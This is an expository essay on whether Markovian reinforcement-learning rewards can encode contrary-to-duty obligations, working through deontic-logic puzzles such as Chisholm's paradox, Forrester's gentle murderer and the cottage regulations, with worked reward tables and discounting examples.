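# Can Markovian rewards express obligations that arise after a norm is violated?

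## Rewards, states and duties that follow a violation

A library borrower ought to return a book by the due date, and a borrower who misses the date ought to pay a fine. The duty to pay arises only when the borrower has broken the duty to return the book on time. In deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, a duty that comes into force when someone violates another duty is called a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, and the violated duty is the *primary obligation*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives other examples: the guilty should confess, and a person who has hurt a friend should apologise. It also notes that most people neglect their primary duties from time to time, and that what they do afterwards still matters.

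In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from numerical rewards by trial and error. A designer who wants the agent to respect a norm usually has to express the norm through these rewards. In the standard setting the rewards are Markovian, meaning that the reward at each step depends only on the situation at that step. Which contrary-to-duty obligations, those that arise after a norm is violated, can a Markovian reward express, and which need a reward that depends on earlier events? Reward machines, which add a small finite memory to the reward, and formulas of temporal logic, which describe whole sequences of events, might express the obligations that Markovian rewards cannot.

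Norms are hard to express as rewards even before one is violated. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) gives the example of a home care robot. A designer can easily reward the robot for quickly finishing chores such as medication reminders, help with showering and breakfast. But designing a reward that correctly balances the robot's obligations and permissions is, in the paper's words, "full of pitfalls".

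### Decision processes and rewards

The usual model of an agent and its surroundings is the *Markov decision process*. It has five parts:

- a set of states, the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s;
- a reward function, which assigns a number to each step;
- a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards.

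In the library case, a state might consist of the date and the book's location, and the actions might be to keep the book, return it, pay, or leave the desk. The transitions are probabilistic. For example, when a borrower sets out to return the book on the last day, there is a small probability that the bus breaks down.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. It is *memoryless* if the choice depends only on the current state. Following a policy produces a run, a sequence of states and actions with a reward at each step, and the *return* of the run is the discounted sum of those rewards:

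G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 10 lowers the return by 10 on the first step, by 9 on the second and by 8.1 on the third. Transitions are partly random, so the same policy can produce different runs. A policy's value is its expected return over those runs, and an optimal policy has the highest value available.

A *Markovian reward* is a number that depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, write it r(s, a, s′). A *history-based reward* may depend on everything that has happened so far. An agent with a Markovian reward can still plan ahead, because it maximises the whole return, so a penalty attached to a later state counts against the actions that lead to it. But a Markovian reward cannot assign different numbers to the same step because of different pasts.

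*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons for accepting the restriction to Markovian rewards. Such rewards are standard in the field, and they fit the view, common in economics and psychology, that reward is the immediate worth of a state of affairs. Rewards that depend on history are also hard to learn from, because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length.

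A norm concerns things like lateness and payment, while a state may be only a list of coordinates. A *labelling function* connects the two by assigning to each state the set of basic statements that are true in it, such as "the book is overdue". Some researchers label only states and others label steps, and the choice matters for norms about actions. *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, 2022) gives the example of a duty to stop at a red light. A label on the state can show that the light is red, but not whether the agent stops, because stopping is an action.

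### Obligations and their violation

O(p) means "it is obligatory that p", and ¬p means "not p". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) defines the other common terms from this one. A *prohibition* on p means that O(¬p) holds, and a *permission* for p means that O(¬p) does not hold. The scheme copies the logic of necessity and possibility. The important difference is that p must be true if it is necessary but may be false if it is obligatory, because people violate their obligations. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025), a paper on learning with several objectives at once, similarly distinguishes norms from ordinary constraints, because norms define ideal behaviour, which actual behaviour may not match.

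Many obligations are conditional. O(p|q) means that p is obligatory when q is true, and it does not apply when q is false. A state violates O(p|q) if q is true and p is false there, and a run complies if it contains no such state.

A contrary-to-duty obligation is a conditional obligation whose condition is itself a violation. Not all conditional obligations are like this. Drivers must stop if pedestrians are waiting at a crossing, but the pedestrians do nothing wrong by waiting. Let r stand for "the book comes back on time" and f for "the borrower pays the fine". The library's two norms are then O(r) and O(f|¬r), and the condition of the second, ¬r, violates the first. Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that the standard logic of obligation mishandles such pairs.

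A violating state is defined by the values of q and p at the same moment, but a breach and its remedy often happen at different times. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's main example, someone promises on Monday to help a friend on Friday, and ought to apologise on Saturday if they didn't help. This duty can be tested only if Saturday's state still shows Friday's failure or the norm refers to more than one moment.

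### Always, eventually, until

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) is a language for statements about whole runs. It adds temporal operators to "and", "or" and "not". Three of these operators matter most for norms.

- *Always*: "always p" is true of a run if p holds at every step. Example: always, the borrower has at most ten books.
- *Eventually*: "eventually p" is true if p holds at some step, now or later. Example: eventually, the borrower pays.
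- *Until*: "p until q" is true if q holds at some step and p holds at every step before it. Example: the borrower's card stays blocked until the borrower pays. This is false of a run in which the card stays blocked for ever and no payment comes.

"Until" can be used to define the other two operators. "Eventually p" means "true until p", where "true" is a statement that always holds, and "always p" means "not eventually not p". The operators can also be combined. For example, "always, if a book comes back late, then eventually the borrower pays" is true of exactly the runs where a payment follows every late return. LTL describes infinite runs, and a version called LTLf uses the same operators for finite runs.

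### Three things "express" can mean

Whether a reward can express a norm depends on what counts as expressing it, and the literature contains at least three standards.

The weakest criterion is *optimal compliance*, which requires that an optimal policy under the reward obeys the norm. For contrary-to-duty obligations, this can be very easy to satisfy. Suppose a borrower can always return the book on time. We can then compare three ways of scoring the possible outcomes.

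| Outcome | Blanket penalty for lateness | Graded penalty | Fine as a mere cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book on time | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Book late, fine paid | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Book late, fine unpaid | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Under all of these returns, the best policy is to bring the book back on time, which violates neither norm. But once a borrower is late, the blanket penalty gives them no reason to pay, and the returns in the last column give them a reason not to pay.

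One repair is to define "optimal" more strictly. Toro Icarte and colleagues require an optimal policy to do best from every state, including states it would never choose to enter, whereas Abel and colleagues compare policies by their value from the start state. If the policy must also do best from the state in which the book is already late, the last column fails the test, because the best action there is to keep the money. Bad luck has a similar effect. Once the bus can break down, even the best policy sometimes leads to lateness, so what it does afterwards affects its value from the start. But optimal compliance still does not compare suboptimal policies with each other. If two careless borrowers are often late for no good reason, and one always pays while the other never does, neither follows an optimal policy, so a test that looks only at optimal policies cannot show which of them behaves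 better.

Abel and colleagues make the same complaint about tasks in general. In their example, an agent moves on a small grid that contains a goal and a fire. If the task is only to reach the goal as fast as possible, it doesn't distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that stays at the start forever, though most designers would care about the difference. They therefore study three richer notions of a task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of runs of a fixed length. A reward realises an ordering of policies if the policies' values from the start state follow that order, and it realises an ordering of runs if the runs' returns follow that order.

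This gives the second standard, *faithful ranking*, which requires the reward to order all behaviours, including imperfect ones, as the norms do. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) offer a reason to think that a reward is about the ranking. A reward of 7, they argue, has no meaning by itself. Rewards are like words, and they refer to a preference over policies, so two reward functions with quite different numbers can mean the same thing. On this view, a library that multiplied every entry in the graded column by ten would not change what its rewards mean. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) starts instead with a preference over histories and examines what conditions that preference must meet before a Markovian reward can represent it.

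Contrary-to-duty obligations directly test whether a reward ranks runs faithfully. A single primary obligation divides runs into those that comply and those that do not, and a blanket penalty reproduces that division well enough. A contrary-to-duty obligation further divides the runs that violate the primary one. According to *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020), complying with such an obligation leads to a better world than not complying, other things being equal, but the world remains imperfect because the original violation still happened. Two grades, ideal and non-ideal, are therefore too few. The late borrower who pays must rank below the punctual one and above the late borrower who does not pay. In the table, only the graded penalty gives that order.

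The most demanding standard is *deontic meaning*, which requires the specification to contain something that means "ought". Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni distinguish this from a more modest aim for LTL. An explicit representation would be an LTL operator that behaves as obligation does, while an implicit one is a formula true of exactly the compliant runs. The obvious way to represent obligation explicitly is to translate "p is obligatory" as "always p". But then "p is permitted" becomes "eventually p", which is wrong because a borrower permitted to take out ten books need never do so. Their general argument against any such operator is that nobody can violate a permission. Every run therefore complies with "p is not obligatory", and some of those runs also comply with "p is obligatory". But no run can make both a formula and its negation true, so the truth of an LTL formula cannot stand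 in for compliance with a norm.

The same distinction applies to rewards. A reward might rank every run exactly as the library's rules require and still contain nothing that marks the fine as a duty. So if a reward doesn't capture the meaning of "ought", that is not evidence that it ranks runs incorrectly, and the ranking is more useful for judging what an agent has an incentive to do.

### What the state records

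Whether a reward is Markovian depends on the set of states over which it is defined, so the same norm can call for a history-based reward over one set and a Markovian reward over another. Two driving rules from Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) illustrate the easy case, in which the current state shows the violation. The first rule is that drivers should keep ten metres from the vehicles in front and behind. The second is that if the vehicle behind is closer than that, the driver should slow down to open more space in front. The second rule is a contrary-to-duty obligation, but the driver can follow it without memory because the violation consists of the current distance to the vehicle behind.

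In the library example, by contrast, two borrowers can be in the same state when only one of them owes anything. Both are at the desk on Friday and both books are back on the shelf, but one book came back on Monday, before the due date, and the other on Thursday, two days after it. If the state consists of the date, the position of the book and the position of the borrower, it is the same for both borrowers, so a Markovian reward must give them the same number if they leave without paying. Omitting the return dates doesn't make the state any worse for predicting where the books will be tomorrow, so a state can be complete enough to forecast the next state and still leave out information that a norm depends on.

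The solution is to add the missing fact to the state. A *violation record* is any part of the state that shows that someone has broken a norm and has not yet made amends. In the library example, it could be a line in the borrower's account that appears when the book becomes overdue and disappears when the borrower pays the fine. With that line in the state, a Markovian reward can penalise leaving the desk with the fine unpaid. Sometimes the physical state already contains the record, as with the gap between cars. Otherwise an institution has to keep it or the designer has to add it.

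*Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) explains that an ordinary decision process can accommodate rewards that depend on history if its states encode enough of that history, but choosing what to encode by hand is often difficult. The logicians José Carmo and Andrew Jones, whose 2002 system the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, set a related requirement. One of their requirements for any adequate treatment of contrary-to-duty obligations is that it can represent that a violation has occurred.

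How much a violation record must hold depends on the duty. If the borrower owes a fixed fine, one bit is enough to record whether it is still owed. If the fine grows by the day, the record must include a count of days. If the borrower has lost the book and must replace it, the record must identify the book.

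## Chisholm's neighbour: the four sentences in deontic logic

In 1963 Roderick Chisholm published a four-page article, "Contrary-to-Duty Imperatives and Deontic Logic", with an example about a man whose neighbours need help. It consists of four sentences:

1. The man ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
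4. He does not go.

Neighbours who expect help may stop looking for it elsewhere, so a man who stays at home does more harm by saying he will visit than by keeping quiet. The third sentence is the contrary-to-duty obligation, because its condition, that he does not go, violates the obligation in the first. The four sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the rest, but Chisholm found that the standard logic of obligation could not preserve both features. Most logicians call this Chisholm's paradox. Kjos-Hanssen (2016), in *Models of the Chisholm set*, prefers "Chisholm's problem", because it is a paradox only for someone who thinks the standard logic is correct.

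### Deriving the contradiction

In standard deontic logic, O(p) means "p is obligatory", and it is true exactly when p is true in every ideal world. A possible world is a complete way things could be, and an ideal world is one in which everybody does what they ought to do. There must always be at least one ideal world. The conditional p → q is the one from elementary logic, false only if p is true and q is false. Two principles follow.

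- If O(p → q) and O(p) are true, then so is O(q). Every ideal world contains both p and p → q, and therefore also q.
- O(p) and O(¬p) are never both true. Otherwise p would be both true and false in some ideal world.

Let g stand for "he goes" and c for "he tells them he is coming", perhaps by calling them. The wording of the four sentences suggests the translations in lines 1 to 4, and three more steps produce the contradiction:

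1. O(g), the first sentence.
2. O(g → c), the second sentence.
3. ¬g → O(¬c), the third sentence.
4. ¬g, the fourth sentence.
5. O(c), from lines 1 and 2 by the first principle.
6. O(¬c), from lines 3 and 4 by elementary logic.
7. ¬O(¬c), from line 5 by the second principle.

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other. The logic has turned a story about a man who stays at home into an impossibility.

The man has stayed at home and should keep quiet, so he is not in the kind of real moral dilemma that might justify giving up the second principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a worse consequence of giving it up. O(c) and O(¬c) could then both be true, but only if there were no ideal worlds. Every statement would be trivially true in all ideal worlds, so everything would be both obligatory and forbidden.

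### Moving the obligation operator

In the translation above, the O is outside the conditional in the second sentence and inside it in the third. Loewer and Belzer (1983) try the other placements in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, using a version of the story in which a woman called Arabella ought to buy a train ticket to visit her grandmother, and ought to call ahead if she buys it. None of the four possible combinations works.

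| Second sentence | Third sentence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(g → c) | ¬g → O(¬c) | Contradiction |
| g → O(c) | ¬g → O(¬c) | The fourth sentence implies the second |
| O(g → c) | O(¬g → ¬c) | The first sentence implies the third |
| g → O(c) | O(¬g → ¬c) | Both of these redundancies |

The second row fails because a conditional with a false condition is automatically true. Since the man does not go, g → O(c) is true, but so is "if he goes, he ought to rob them". The third row fails because he goes in all the ideal worlds, so any conditional that begins "if he does not go" is true in all of them, whatever follows. O(¬g → ¬c) is therefore true, but so is O(¬g → c). The man at home can comply with the first by keeping quiet and with the second by calling, and the logic provides no basis for preferring either.

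The failure in the third row is the most instructive for contrary-to-duty obligations in general. Ideal worlds contain no violations, so a theory based only on ideal worlds can't specify how to respond to a violation. The blanket penalty for late library books had the same defect, since a late borrower scored zero whether or not they paid.

The second row has another fault. It gives both O(g) and O(¬c), which standard deontic logic lets us combine into O(g ∧ ¬c), where ∧ means "and". The man then ought to visit his neighbours unannounced, which nobody in the story wants. The logicians Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot called this sort of result the *pragmatic oddity*. It looks odder still in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's promise example, where someone ought both to keep a promise and to apologise for not keeping it.

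According to Loewer and Belzer, most deontic logicians blame the conditional for the contradiction, following Georg Henrik von Wright, who founded modern deontic logic in 1951. On this view, conditional obligation is a basic notion rather than an ordinary conditional with an O attached somewhere. The second and third sentences become O(c|g) and O(¬c|¬g). Neither follows from the other sentences, and the whole set is consistent. But a conditional obligation is of little use until someone can derive from it what a particular person ought to do, and the contradiction can return at that point.

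### Two ways to detach a duty

Deriving an unconditional obligation from a conditional one is called *detachment*. There are two rules for it.

- *Factual detachment*: from O(p|q) and q, infer O(p). The man ought to keep quiet if he does not go, and he does not go, so he ought to keep quiet.
- *Deontic detachment*: from O(p|q) and O(q), infer O(p). The man ought to tell his neighbours if he goes, and he ought to go, so he ought to tell them.

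The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* points out that lines 5 and 6 of the derivation are in effect these two inferences. So a new symbol for conditional obligation does not by itself remove the problem. Anyone who accepts both rules without restriction, and holds that O(p) and O(¬p) cannot both be true, will derive a contradiction from Chisholm's story.

Each rule has much in its favour. People normally use factual detachment when they apply conditional duties. The library's rule about fines would be pointless if an overdue book never led to a duty to pay. Deontic detachment is useful for planning and for reasoning about rules. *Chisholm's Paradox and Conditional Oughts* (Saint Croix and Thomason, 2014) gives an example from employment. If employees ought to work on weekdays that are not holidays, and ought to be paid for every day they work, then a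 payroll office can conclude, before it knows who will turn up, that they ought to be paid for those weekdays.

Factual detachment also causes problems when nobody has done anything wrong. In another example from Saint Croix and Thomason, Jones ought to pay a carpet-cleaning bill if he has received it, but ought not to pay if he has received it and the carpet was never cleaned. If he receives a bill for cleaning that was never done, unrestricted factual detachment yields both a duty to pay and a duty not to pay. In 1982, Job van Eck described the general difficulty as a dilemma. Nobody can take a conditional obligation seriously if it can never lead to an unconditional one. But if it always does, two conditional obligations with opposite results become inconsistent once both their conditions are true, though many such pairs seem harmless.

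Kjos-Hanssen notes that a duty can go unfulfilled either because it held only other things being equal, and they were not equal, or because somebody violated it. Jones does nothing wrong by leaving the bill unpaid, since the uncleaned carpet cancels the duty to pay. But the man who stays at home violates a duty that still holds. A theory that treated his absence as an exception to the first sentence would avoid the contradiction, but it would also excuse his violation.

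Loewer and Belzer compare two logics that each accept only one of the rules. David Lewis's system, which ranks worlds from better to worse instead of dividing them into ideal and other worlds, has deontic detachment but not factual detachment. One can use it to derive what holds in the best worlds, but not what Arabella ought to do now that she has no ticket. Azizah al-Hibri's system has only factual detachment. Since Arabella does not buy the ticket, the system implies that she ought not to call and never had a duty to call. Loewer and Belzer find this implausible, because they think she had a duty to visit and to call, and lost it when it became certain that she would not visit. They give the example of their own paper, which they were obliged to finish by 1 August 1981 until the editor extended the deadline.

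This suggests that the trouble comes from ignoring time. *Deontic Logic with Defeasible Detachment* (1995), a doctoral dissertation, sorts deontic logics by the detachment rules they allow. It finds no good reason to discard either rule and notes that systems with both typically restrict them by time.

### Obligations at a moment

A duty may hold on one day and require action on another. According to *Temporal Aspects of Obligations in Deontic Logic*, a history of the field from 1951 to 1981, Patricia Greenspan explicitly used the time at which an "ought" holds to tackle Chisholm's paradox. In *Deontic Logic as Founded on Tense Logic*, first given as a conference talk in 1970, Thomason (1981) goes further and argues that we cannot decide which inferences about obligation are valid without a theory of time.

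In Thomason's main example, he promises his wife at 3:00 to buy a can of dog food by 4:00. At 3:45 he spends all his money on bubble gum and comic books. "You ought to get the dog food" is now useless as advice, since he could get it only by stealing. He ought to tell his wife that there won't be any. Thomason concludes that the truth of an "ought" depends on which choices one presumes to be open, and that these change over time.

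A branching tree makes the idea precise. Its trunk is the past, its branches are the possible futures, and each path from the root to a tip is a complete history. Lennart Åqvist and Jaap Hoepelman studied deontic logics of this kind in the same 1981 volume as Thomason, and van Eck's 1982 system also made obligation relative to time. Loewer and Belzer add a ranking of whole histories by how well they meet some system of values. In their definition, O(p) is true at time t in a history h if p is true in all the best histories that agree with h up to t. Some ideal history is possible at the beginning, but later events and bad choices may rule it out, and the duty is then to bring about one of the "best histories that remain".

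Chisholm's story can be modelled as a small tree. Suppose the last bus to the neighbours leaves at noon, and at one o'clock the man can telephone to say he is coming, either from the bus or from home. He may or may not take the bus and may or may not call, which gives four histories. The best is the one in which he takes the bus and calls. Of the two in which he misses the bus, the better is the one in which he does not call.

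| Time and situation | Histories still open | Best of these | What he ought to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00, at home | All four | Takes the bus and calls | Take the bus, and call at one |
| 12:30, on the bus | The two in which he took it | Takes the bus and calls | Call at one |
| 12:30, at home | The two in which he missed it | Misses the bus and does not call | Not call at one |

At eleven the man ought to call at one o'clock, but at half past twelve, still at home, he ought not to make that call. These obligations conflict in content but hold at different times, and only O(p) and O(¬p) at the same time would be inconsistent. Deontic detachment gives the duty to call at eleven, when he can still go, and after noon factual detachment gives the duty not to call.

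The lazy man may have decided by breakfast not to go. It is then already true at eleven that he will not go, but it is not yet settled, because he could still change his mind and catch the bus. Factual detachment must wait until the condition is settled. If it applied as soon as the condition was true, anyone who was going to break the duty to visit would already be free of the duty to announce the visit. Rönnedal (2018), in *Temporal Alethic Dyadic Deontic Logic and the Contrary-to-Duty Obligation Paradox*, develops a system of this type, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies it to the broken promise. On Monday it ought to be the case that you do not apologise on Saturday, because you ought to keep your promise and so have nothing to apologise for. On Friday, once you have failed to turn up, you ought to apologise on Saturday. This also at least partly answers van Eck's dilemma,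 because a conditional obligation does lead to an unconditional one, but only when its condition lies in the present or past or has become unavoidable.

Considering time does not resolve the case of the carpet-cleaning bill, where both conditions may have been settled for weeks. Loewer and Belzer therefore require a further premise for detaching a duty, that the settled fact is *ethically sufficient*, meaning no other fact would change the verdict. They mention the legal case of Riggs, who murdered his grandfather after the grandfather had left him money in a valid will. The will was a reason to let Riggs inherit, but it was not sufficient, and the court decided against him.

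None of this depends on the examples being about morality. Saint Croix and Thomason use a card game in which Jones picks either a queen or a two in each of two rounds. He wins $500 if he picks the queen both times, $350 if he never picks it, $250 if he picks it only in the second round and nothing if he picks it only in the first. Jones ought to begin with the queen, and if he does, he ought to pick it again. But if he begins with the two, he ought to pick the two again, since changing to the queen would cost him $100. A player who tried to return to the original plan after a mistake would therefore do worse than one who worked out the best choice from where he was.

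Jones controls everything that happens in this game, and the man in the story controls everything except perhaps the bus. When outcomes also depend on chance or on other people, an agent can choose only an action, which may lead to several histories. Horty (1996), in *Agency and obligation*, handles this by defining what an agent ought to do by comparing actions in branching time, using a dominance ordering adapted from the theory of choice under uncertainty.

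### What becomes of the violation

Under the time-indexed definition above, it becomes obligatory after noon that the man does not go, because he misses the bus in every history that remains open, including the best one. Loewer and Belzer acknowledge this awkward consequence with a more disturbing example. Hitler's murder of millions of Jews is settled history, so by their definition it now "ought to be" the case. They reply that it does not follow that this ought to have been so in the 1930s, and that we can still blame Hitler now. Their "ought" is for people who are deliberating, and nobody can deliberate about what is already settled.

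But people also judge what is already settled. Thomason imagines a recording angel who lists his misdemeanours. At 3:45 the angel considers the choices Thomason should still have had, and relative to those choices he ought to get the dog food and has earned a black mark. Loewer and Belzer handle such judgments with a second operator, which is evaluated over the histories that were open some number of steps earlier. At half past twelve, the ordinary operator yields the advice "do not call", while the backward-looking one, set to eleven o'clock, yields the judgment that the man ought to have gone.

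Advice can also depend on the past, because the ranking applies to whole histories. For example, whether someone ought to apologise on Saturday depends on whether they broke a promise on Friday. These two cases are on different branches of the tree, and each branch includes its own past, so the tree doesn't need a separate record of violations.

### The dog at the cottage

Some contrary-to-duty obligations seem to involve no passage of time. Under the cottage regulations that Prakken and Sergot imagine, there ought to be no dog. If there is no dog, there ought to be no warning sign, and if there is a dog, there ought to be a warning sign. In their example, there is a dog. All of this concerns the same moment, so one duty can't hold first and then be replaced by another.

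The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that the contradiction returns here in many time-indexed systems. There ought to be no dog, and without a dog there ought to be no sign, so by deontic detachment there ought to be no sign. But the dog is there now, so by factual detachment there ought to be a sign. Giving every statement the same time index doesn't remove the contradiction. The owner is breaking the ban on dogs for as long as the dog stays in the garden, so it would be strange for a defender of time-indexing to reply that the ban no longer guides anyone about the present moment because the dog is already there.

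The objection is serious for accounts that rely on time alone. It is less serious for the broader idea that an "ought" depends on which facts we hold fixed, since we can hold a fact fixed before it is in the past. José Carmo and Andrew Jones do this by distinguishing what is fixed given the decisions people have made from what would be fixed whatever they decided. If the owner has firmly decided to keep the dog, the *actual* obligation is to put up a sign, while the *ideal* obligation is still to have no dog. Kjos-Hanssen discusses a version with one more step, in which an owner with a dog and no sign ought to put up a fence. Whether the owner actually ought to remove the dog, put up the sign or build the fence then depends on how much of the situation can still change.

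The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" does not seem to have these two meanings, and that it is unclear which of them should guide action. Ideally you ought to keep your promise and not apologise, and actually you ought to apologise, but you can't do both. Saint Croix and Thomason avoid the first complaint by using a single "ought" and varying the set of options to which it applies. Saying or supposing that Jones will not help his neighbours removes the options in which he does, and the next "ought" concerns only those left. Thomason had earlier compared this to "everyone came to the party", where "everyone" has one meaning but covers different people on different occasions. This seems the more natural reading of the cottage regulations. The second complaint can be answered in the same way, because the advice worth following holds fixed whatever the listener really cannot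 or will not change. But if that includes what the listener will not change, a stubborn owner could refuse to remove the dog and thereby exchange the duty to remove it for an easier duty to buy a sign.

### What an adequate representation must do

Carmo and Jones's list of requirements for any treatment of contrary-to-duty obligations had grown to nine by 2002, and four of them are central to Chisholm's story. The representation must be consistent, and its sentences must be independent, so that none follows from the others. It must yield the actual obligation after the violation, which here is to keep quiet. It must also still count the violation as a violation. Carmo and Jones meet this last requirement by defining an obligation that p as violated if p is ideally obligatory and false. Putting up the sign fulfils the owner's actual obligation, but the ban on dogs remains violated under this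 definition.

These requirements are hard to satisfy together. A logic can easily stay consistent by letting the primary obligation lapse when someone breaks it, but then no obligation remains to count as violated. If the primary obligation stays in force alongside the new one, the result is the pragmatic oddity, which another requirement on the list rules out.

Carmo and Jones also ask that the second and third sentences have the same logical form, although Chisholm worded them differently. As Kjos-Hanssen explains, whether an obligation is contrary to duty depends on what else is obligatory. If the cottage owners' association lifted its ban on dogs, the rule about signs would stop being a contrary-to-duty obligation even though its wording stayed the same, so it should not need a new translation.

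A system designed around such a list can still contain errors. Carmo and Jones proposed a further condition on the models of their first system, but Kjos-Hanssen constructed a counterexample in which it conflicts with the other conditions, in a paper that was originally a 1996 term paper at the University of Oslo. More recent work tends to check the requirements one at a time. In their survey of the field, Parent and van der Torre use Chisholm's paradox and the cottage regulations as test examples, and list factual detachment, deontic detachment and the detection of violations as separate properties that a logic may or may not have.

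*Chisholm's Paradox Revisited* (Won, 2021) traces the conflict to the use of "ought" both to state rules and to judge particular situations. In the bus example, the rules about calling stay the same all day, but the judgment about what the man should do changes at noon. A reward function is like the rules in that its designer has to fix it before anyone knows whether the man will catch the bus, and it has to give the right incentives in both cases.

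## The gentle murderer and the empty medicine cabinet: violations the current state shows

In 1984 the philosopher James Forrester published a puzzle about two duties. Smith ought not to murder Jones, but if he does murder Jones, he ought to do it gently. The second duty is contrary-to-duty, as in Chisholm's story, but here Smith breaks the first duty and keeps or breaks the second in a single act, so no time passes between the violation and the second-best conduct. *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic* (Joaquin, 2023) reports that the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda called this "the deepest paradox of deontic logic" in a 1985 talk. Forrester's puzzle is a variant of Arthur Prior's Good Samaritan puzzle of 1958, in which a duty to help the victim of a robbery seems to imply that the robbery ought to have happened.

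Let m stand for "Smith murders Jones" and g for "Smith murders Jones gently". The contradiction takes five lines:

1. O(¬m), the first duty.
2. m → O(g), the second duty.
3. m, the fact that Smith commits the murder.
4. O(g), from lines 2 and 3.
5. O(m), from line 4, because a gentle murder is a murder.

Lines 1 and 5 cannot both be true in standard deontic logic. Line 5 depends on the principle that whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory. *Reply to "Forrester's Paradox"* (1986) lists the paradox's ingredients as the two rules, standard deontic logic, a principle for detaching adverbs, and a statement of fact.

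In *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, Prakken and Sergot (1997) find that the usual remedies fail here. Assigning the duties to different times doesn't help, because Smith could still stop while he is killing Jones, so the first duty is still in force, and once Jones is dead, it is already settled whether the killing was gentle. Some logicians distinguish the obligatory act from the circumstances that make it obligatory, but the murder and the gentle murder are both acts. Prakken and Sergot also give a variant in which a holiday cottage must have no fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. Having a fence and having a white fence are both states.

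One could also give up the rule behind line 5, but someone who must not kill should be able to use that rule to infer that they must not kill by strangling. The second duty is also not an exception to the first, unlike the uncleaned carpet, which was an exception to the duty to pay the bill. Prakken and Sergot add a regulation that cottages by the sea may have fences. The owner of a seaside fence breaks no rule, but the owner of a white fence inland still has to pay any fine for having a fence.

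This leaves line 4, a case of factual detachment. As in Chisholm's story, the rule must not apply until its condition is settled. Otherwise, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man who is going to kill his mother for an inheritance would already have a duty to kill her gently, although he can still avoid killing her at all.

### Ranking the worlds

Prakken and Sergot attribute the problem to dividing worlds into ideal and non-ideal ones, since "if you kill, kill gently" requires comparing worlds that are all non-ideal. Bengt Hansson in 1969 and David Lewis in 1974 instead ranked worlds from better to worse. In their *ordering semantics*, O(p|q) is true when p holds in all the best worlds in which q holds, and an unconditional O(p) is true when p holds in the best worlds overall.

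In the cottage example, worlds without a fence rank highest, worlds with a white fence come next, and worlds with a fence of another colour come last. The best worlds have no fence, so there ought to be none. Among worlds with a fence, the best have a white one, so if there is a fence, it ought to be white. Both statements remain true of an owner whose fence is brown, and they don't conflict, because the second is about the best an owner can do given a fence. The owner has an unconditional duty to have a white fence only if the fence is unavoidable. Prakken and Sergot hold that a firm decision to keep the fence is not enough to create this duty, because the ban also applies to owners who have made up their minds.

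Under this definition, O(q|q) is true whenever q is possible, so given that Smith murders Jones, he ought to murder Jones. Critics often cite this as a fundamental flaw. Prakken and Sergot reply that it means only that Smith murders Jones in the best worlds where he murders Jones, which is trivial.

### From a ranking to rewards

A reward can copy such a ranking directly. Suppose that Smith has three actions, with these rewards:

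| Smith's action | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| No murder | 0 | 0 |
| Gentle murder | −10 | −10 |
| Violent murder | −15 | −100 |

Under either reward, the best action is not to murder Jones, which gives the first duty. If that action is removed, the best remaining one is to murder him gently, which gives the second. The gentle murder still scores below zero, so complying with the second duty doesn't cancel the violation of the first. The same method works for any ranking of finitely many outcomes. The designer numbers them from worst to best, so the best outcomes under each condition have the highest number available.

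These rewards are Markovian because each one depends only on what Smith does at that step. Later states don't have to show how Jones died, since Smith already received the reward at the time of the act.

A fence stays up, so its reward arrives every day. Let the daily reward be 0 without a fence, −10 with a white one and −15 with a brown one, and let the discount factor be 0.9. Painting a brown fence white today then gains 5 on each later day, which is worth 5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 45 now. Removing it gains 15 on each later day, which is worth 135. An owner who can do either at little cost will remove the fence, and one who cannot remove it will paint it if the paint costs less than 45. When costs compete with penalties in this way, an owner can choose to accept a penalty because avoiding it would cost more, a problem that comes up again with the unlawfully collected record. Logicians have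 disagreed about whether the owner's "actual" duty is to tear the fence down or to paint it. Under an optimal policy, the answer depends on which actions are available and what they cost.

Rewards are also relevant to a weakness that Prakken and Sergot find in ordering semantics. In their example of the considerate assassin, one must not kill or offer anyone a cigarette, but an assassin who does kill ought to offer the victim a cigarette first. On one natural reading these rules contradict each other, because a rule about how to kill should still be consistent with the ban on offering cigarettes. Under ordering semantics there is no contradiction. The best worlds contain neither killings nor offers of cigarettes, but the definition doesn't require the best worlds with a killing to resemble the best worlds overall.

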